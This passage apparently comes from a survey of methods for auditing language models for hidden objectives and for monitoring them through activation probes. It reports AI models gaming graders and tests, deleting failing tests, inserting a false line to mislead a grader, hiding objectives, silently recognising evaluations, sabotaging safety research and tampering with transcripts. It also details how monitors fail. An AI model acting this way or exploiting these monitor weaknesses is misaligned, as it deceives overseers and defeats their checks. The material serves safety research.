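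In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a second program pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that helped was trained on text that included the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed with an SAE trained on other text. They worry that an SAE may be a complicated way to search for incriminating data in this game.

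In the Llama copy, Sheshadri and colleagues found a relevant feature in a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. The feature was active on the documents and when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or quoted a country's population in brackets. In the original Llama, it was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have raised suspicion. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

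These searches found clues in the training data and features connected with reward-model biases, but they did not isolate a part of the network that sets the objective. In the Haiku model, the bias-related features are often active at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. One would expect this of a standing objective, but also of the model's standing knowledge about itself. Researchers could separate the two by training another copy on the same documents and rewarding it for avoiding the biases. That copy would know just as much about reward models but pursue the opposite goal, so any feature both copies shared would represent the knowledge.

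### Searching only what other models lack

An SAE typically produces tens of thousands of features, and nearly all of them are unrelated to a hidden objective. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) narrow the search by first subtracting what the audited model has in common with other models.

1. They run the same text through four reference models and train one sparse dictionary, the atlas, for all of them. An encoder turns the four sets of activations into a single list of features z, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds its activations from z.

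2. They run the text through the audited model and fit one new linear decoder D, which predicts that model's activations h from the same z.

3. They compute what the prediction misses, r = h − Dz, and train an ordinary SAE on r.

Features from the last step describe activity that the reference models' features cannot account for. To test the method, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen, by training small sets of added weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of epicycles (in which planets move in circles upon circles) and the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds for each model). On Mistral, neither an SAE trained on the model alone nor a dictionary trained on a pair of models achieved this.

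They also checked that the model used what they had found. Intervening on the leftover part while the model ran reduced the rate of the planted behaviour to zero for all three objectives in both models. Matched harmless controls stayed at zero, but a rate of zero cannot fall, so this comparison would not show whether the edit had damaged something else.

Promoting a fictional brand is an easy objective to find this way. The reference models have not learned about the brand, so the atlas has no feature for it and must leave it in r. The brand's name also appears whenever the model acts on the objective. An objective of pleasing reward models would be harder to find, because it leads the model to do things any model might do, such as putting chocolate in a recipe or adding a decimal place, and only the reason for them is unusual. The large amount of ordinary activity in r could also obscure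 the objective, since the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variance in Qwen's unexplained.

The causal check is ambiguous for the same reason. If the model could no longer name the dessert, it would stop promoting it even if it were still disposed to do so, much as subtracting the cheese vector probably stopped the mouse from seeing the cheese. An experimenter could test for this by telling the edited model that the brand had changed its name and seeing whether it promoted the brand under the new name.

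### Turning activations into sentences

SAE features need labels, and the labels can mislead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces the list of features with a passage of English. It has two parts, each adapted from a copy of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a text t about it. The *reconstructor* reads only t and outputs an estimate R(t) of the activation. Training minimises the average of

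‖h − R(t)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the smaller this error is.

The formula doesn't require t to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60–80% after full training.

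An experimenter can also edit the text and turn the change into a steering vector. In one test, a prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text for a single token, ran both texts through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, its behaviour on this prompt is fragile, and the effect did not appear through Anthropic's public service. Even if the result is taken at face value, the edit is comparable to moving the cheese in the mouse's network, because it changes which answer appears to earn the reward but not whatever made the model favour rewarded answers.

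### Reading the planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents audit the Haiku model. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on generic text without the planted documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, among agents that could not search the training data, those with an NLA found the root cause in 12–15% of runs, and those without one in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

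An agent won if its report established that the model had learned that its odd behaviours were documented biases of reward models. That knowledge is not quite enough to show what goal the model pursues.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it might have been recalling the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which is evidence against pure recall, since recall should not depend so much on the layer. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would test this more directly. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since the text points to the secret either way.

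Agents that could search the early training text, which contained the documents, did no better with an NLA. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than these agents, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages of training and looked mainly there.

### Suspicions the model did not mention

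Anthropic has also used NLAs on models that were not given a secret objective, for example to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's text for any of them indicated a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations.

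The model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when those beliefs should change. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they steered away from it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never raised it. However, the measure misses some cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

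### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards the wrong thing. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Suppose an activation is +1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. A verbaliser could write "the cheese is on the right" for +1 and "the cheese is on the left" for −1. If the reconstructor had learned the same convention, the reconstruction error would be zero even though every sentence was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for secret codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, and found that reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. The swapped sentences would pass that check,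 because a faithful translation of a false sentence still identifies the same activation.

Starting the verbaliser on accurate summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, but its texts often contain false details about the passage the model is reading. For example, a text might mention a particular king when the passage is only about that king's dynasty. Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers found these patterns in claims they could check against the passage, and nobody knows whether they hold for claims about what the model intends.

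The steering results answer part of the objection, because steering with swapped sentences would push the model the wrong way. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state in the odd-number test is causally connected to the choice, but point out that it could be a belief about reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer. They make a similar point about awareness of tests, arguing that a state that represented how artificial a prompt looked, or that it had the format of a benchmark, would have responded to the same manipulations.

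Benchmark format probably doesn't explain the steering result, since the vector came from comparing matched prompts with and without an announcement of a test. But the NLA could be detecting testing as a topic. It flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions in a control set, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The best evidence that the NLA's texts can be right is a case where researchers later found the cause of the model's behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts referred to that language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model represented the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

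In a broader test, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and measured how each one changed when they edited the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with an NLA, an SAE or a model trained to answer questions about activations did no better than an agent that only read the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and a model might represent a hidden objective more clearly. Still, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, which would include the claim that a model acted in order to please a grader.

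### Auditing without looking inside

If a model answered honestly, an auditor could ask it what its objective was. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the expense, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When they questioned it afterwards, its admissions identified the runs with a secret objective almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model). It also revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task.

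However, the secret was an instruction in the model's prompt. The model could still read that instruction, and confessed to it whether or not it had managed to carry it out. A model with a trained objective has no such text to read. The Llama copy's early confessions show that a model can report a trained objective, but an interrogator would have to elicit that report after training had taught the model to hide the objective.

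Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, needs only the model's answers. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scores each answer by

log P(answer | "the assistant secretly wants to harm the user") − log P(answer | a neutral description),

where both descriptions are slightly longer in practice. Amram gave a model a secret wish to harm its user, told it to act helpfully anyway and filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. Summed over 30 answers, the score distinguished this model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, when asked to tell them apart, scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The auditor has to suspect the right intention in advance, and this one also came from the prompt. Even when a question gave the model an opportunity to do harm, it was no more harmful than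 usual, so the score may reflect traces of the prompt's wording and not an aim that guided the model's behaviour.

Objectives and habits that come from training are harder to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for finding them, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems. An AI agent questioned each version using ordinary chat and one extra tool, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

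| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the auditor supplies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
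| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the results, and the tools did not help without it. SAEs gave little help on any type of model, though on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8. Two of the tools that used a helper reached 15.

The ranking of the tools depends heavily on how the model learned the behaviour. Half of the versions learned it from documents describing it. Among those with the weaker training against confession, the tool that has the model continue plain text succeeded in 86.6% of runs. This tool prompts the model for text in the same format as the documents, so it may be retrieving them. The other half learned from example conversations. Among those with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage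 points.

The success rates also depend on how well the agent uses each tool. For a model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on those features.

Few of the 14 behaviours clearly involve an objective. One model "secretly wants" its users to become attached to it, but another just grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which need not serve a goal. AuditBench therefore ranks methods for discovering what a model does, and a tool that reads activations might be more useful for finding the reason behind a behaviour.

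### Are planted objectives a fair test?

Researchers plant objectives so that they can check their findings against a known answer, which they couldn't do when searching for a goal in the survival-game agent. But a planted objective may leave clues that others lack. The Haiku model was trained on a detailed description of its objective that included the term "reward model", and both the SAE and the NLA succeeded by finding that vocabulary. An objective that developed through trial and error may not correspond to any phrase.

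Planted objectives may also be unusually concentrated. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, and that an objective acquired more gradually could be more diffuse. Planted objectives also differ in how well they are hidden. In a blind test in January 2026, an auditor at Anthropic working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage their users' work and cleared two ordinary ones. Nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so the test covered only the easy case.

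Some experiments come closer to ordinary training. OpenAI trained models to give wrong information on particular subjects, and they became misaligned on others. Features for a "misaligned persona" distinguished these models from well-behaved ones. The researchers had not aimed for the wider misbehaviour. However, a persona is a general character and does not specify a model's goal. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to sabotage safety research. When researchers asked about its goals, it gave a friendly reply, but in its private reasoning it wrote that its real goal was to maximise reward. Such a model would be a better subject for an audit than one that had read about its objective, because its makers trained in the cheating but not the other behaviour.

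The closest thing to a natural example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's texts described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had not written this itself. This resembles the objective that Marks and colleagues planted, but here researchers have no known objective to check their findings against. One false line in one task could be a local trick or part of a general aim of satisfying graders. Researchers could test this by giving the model similar tasks with different graders, including some who would reward it for admitting the macro, and seeing whether it changed its code to suit each one.

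## Monitoring a model's aims with internal signals

Testing a model with one grader after another takes time, and a developer may need a warning while the model is still working. A monitor can give that warning by checking each conversation or task as it happens. It needs a signal that predicts bad conduct reliably, early enough for someone to intervene, and on inputs unlike those in the monitor's training data. The developer doesn't need evidence that the network uses the signal, just as a prosthesis can work with any brain signal that reveals what its user wants.

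In the two-unit network, for example, an operator who wanted a warning before the agent went left could monitor the idle unit, h2, as easily as h1. But monitoring h2 works only while the two units agree. If a new kind of maze makes h2 respond to something else, warnings based on h2 become wrong even though the agent behaves as before. A monitor that read h1 would still be right, because h1 determines the action. Evidence that the agent uses a signal is therefore a reason to expect that a monitor reading that signal will keep working in untested conditions.

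### Probes for cheating

Several recent monitors look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50–96% of runs by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. The definition seems broad. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest model might do too.

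The company's researchers took the difference between average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. This gave them a direction that accompanies reward hacking. They then looked for the internet passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into street maps by hiding information in the image.

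These passages are good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, since they have little in common with the code it came from. They also show that the direction responds to text about cheating, so an agent honestly repairing a test that others have exploited might set off the alarm. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

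In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of a similar monitor in detail. They had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems, and in some runs they let it edit the tests as well as its own program. Under neutral instructions, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs, so they used prompts that permitted shortcuts. They collected 173,561 runs and had GPT-5.4 judge most of them from the final code and tests.

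The labels marked every attempt to cheat, successful or not. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has tried to cheat, yet a label for successful cheating would count that run as honest. In runs with editable tests, detectors trained on labels for successful cheating had AUCs of 0.13–0.65 at spotting attempts, and most did worse than guessing. When trained on labels for attempts, all reached about 0.95 or more. These AUCs compare runs on the same problem, so a detector cannot score well by recognising the problems that are easiest to cheat on.

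| What the monitor uses | AUC on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Activations while the model writes its code | 0.987 |
| 22 simple features of the final code and tests | 0.985 |
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to look for cheating | 0.785 |
| Activations and the 22 features together | 0.997 |

The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The activations alone were barely better than the simple features, but this comparison favours monitors that read the files, because GPT-5.4 made its judgements from those same files and so every shortcut in the data was visible in them.

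Activations have the advantage of being available before the model finishes. When three-quarters of the last answer had been written, the activation monitor's AUC was already 0.949. The monitor was less dependable on unfamiliar forms of cheating. When its training data contained no tampering with tests, it detected tampering with AUCs of 0.76–0.82. The researchers also tried two versions of the monitor on a different set of programming tasks that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. The version that had done best in development scored 0.634 and the other scored 0.917, so developers who relied on results from familiar tasks would have chosen the worse version.

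### Why not just read the text?

Anthropic is turning to activations because it expects text to become less revealing. Lindsey explains that as models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining these incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

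Goodfire adds an example from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Some tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so a monitor that read only those transcripts could have missed what they did.

To show that activations help when a model's text doesn't reveal its misbehavior, researchers need such episodes and independent evidence that the model misbehaved. Server logs could provide that evidence if the model broke into a server, but there may be no such record of a subtler aim, such as pleasing a grader.

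### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor can be hard to use when bad conduct is rare. Suppose that 100 episodes in a million are bad, and that a monitor detects 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

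The same monitor would seem excellent where cheating is common. If half of the million episodes were bad, the lowest rate Goodfire found, about 99% of its alarms would be real. At the 0.9% rate Jiang and colleagues measured under neutral instructions, a monitor with their best error rates would raise alarms that were real about 47% of the time. Monitors may therefore be most useful in training runs where models cheat often, because developers can use them to find and repair the tasks that encourage cheating.

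One way to handle rare events is to use a lightweight probe to choose which episodes receive a more resource-intensive review, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes. In the example with 100 bad episodes, the reviewer would need to review only 1% of all traffic. If the reviewer confirmed 90% of the real alarms and wrongly upheld 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the probe and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, but both might well wrongly flag an honest agent working on an exploited test.

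A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless episodes score higher than every bad one, and the other 92 score lower than every bad one. The AUC is 0.92, but an operator who can accept only five false alarms has to set the threshold above the scores of all the bad episodes, so the monitor catches none of them.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result with a real agent. The agent read material in which an attacker had planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether it would carry them out. The probe had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts. But with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, and another probe on the same activations detected two of the cases. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20%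 on new cases, because the new cases differed from those Gao had used to set the thresholds.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, an honest agent checked 50 times during a task has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of setting off at least one.

Confirming that false alarms are rare also takes many harmless episodes. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of seeing no alarms in 59 independent harmless episodes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Gao therefore needs at least 59 such episodes to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, keeping them below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes.

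### Probes that detect the format

A monitor can pass every test its developers run and still detect the wrong thing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on problems that required deduction, generalising from examples or finding the best explanation. The probes were right 100% of the time, but each type of problem came from a different test set with its own vocabulary and layout, so the probes could have been recognising the test sets.

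Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from the test set, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing. The drop was almost inevitable, because the test set and the type of reasoning were effectively the same label, so removing one removed the other. They concede that they may also have removed real information about reasoning. The experiment shows that the perfect score was not evidence of separate types of reasoning inside the model, but it leaves open whether the model has them.

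In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts independently. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages seemed to detect when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was being tested. But when Devbunova rewrote chat messages in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test item phrased as conversation. A new probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. Those conversational items all came from one dataset, so the new probe may also rely on a shortcut.

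Monitors for agents have the same weakness. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) also studied agents that read planted instructions. One probe was trained to distinguish runs that ended in an unsafe action from all other runs, including runs without an attack, but it mostly learned to detect the planted text. It perfectly separated runs in which the agent resisted an attack from runs without one, but its AUC for predicting which attacked agents would give in was only 0.67.

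When Sinha trained probes only on attacked runs, the best one predicted the unsafe action up to two steps ahead with an AUC of 0.85. A simple classifier using the visible text did equally well, while one using descriptions from a natural language autoencoder scored 0.57. Detecting an attack may still be useful, but an operator who assumed that every attacked agent would obey the attack would stop many that were about to resist.

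### When the model changes

Developers update their models regularly, and a probe that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that storing a model's weights with less precision had little effect on probes, but light fine-tuning often degraded them. The information usually survived the update, but no longer lay along the direction the probe was reading. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured a similar loss in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, where light training on when to refuse requests reduced the AUC of standard probes by roughly 8–10 points.

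Fine-tuning can break a probe even if the probe reads a signal that the network uses, because the network may keep using the same information but encode it along a different direction in its activations. Evidence that the network uses the signal is more helpful when the inputs change and the weights stay the same. Operators have to test the probe again after each update, since its scores may not show that it has stopped working. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less informative.

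### Detecting cheating and detecting an aim

All of these monitors check for something a model is doing or about to do, but a standing objective may have no visible effect for long periods. Suppose one coding agent aims to satisfy its grader and another aims to write good code. If the tests are thorough, both may write the same honest program, and a monitor for cheating should flag neither. A monitor for objectives would have to tell the two agents apart.

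Probes have detected cheating in progress, and Sinha's probes gave a short warning of one specific action. None of these experiments detected a standing objective before it influenced behaviour. The auditors who found the planted objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 came closer, but the model was already acting on it.

One experiment labeled activations by how the model had been trained instead of how it behaved. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on examples of reward hacking and a second copy of each on ordinary instructions. They gave both versions the same prompts and trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell which version had produced the activations, regardless of what it had written in a particular answer.

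They then applied the classifiers to new versions of the models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of examples. Scores generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, although they levelled off for Qwen. The classifiers may be detecting a disposition to cheat, or they may have learned the style of the training examples. The signal was strongest near the start of Llama's reasoning and near the end of Qwen's, so a threshold based on one model's early reasoning might give no early warning in another.

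A better test would record internal signals from models with different objectives on tasks where they behave alike, train a probe to distinguish the models, and try it on others whose developers instilled the objectives in different ways. This would require many models, because all the answers from one model count as a single example of an objective. Gao calculates that keeping false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence would take at least 59 separately trained harmless models.
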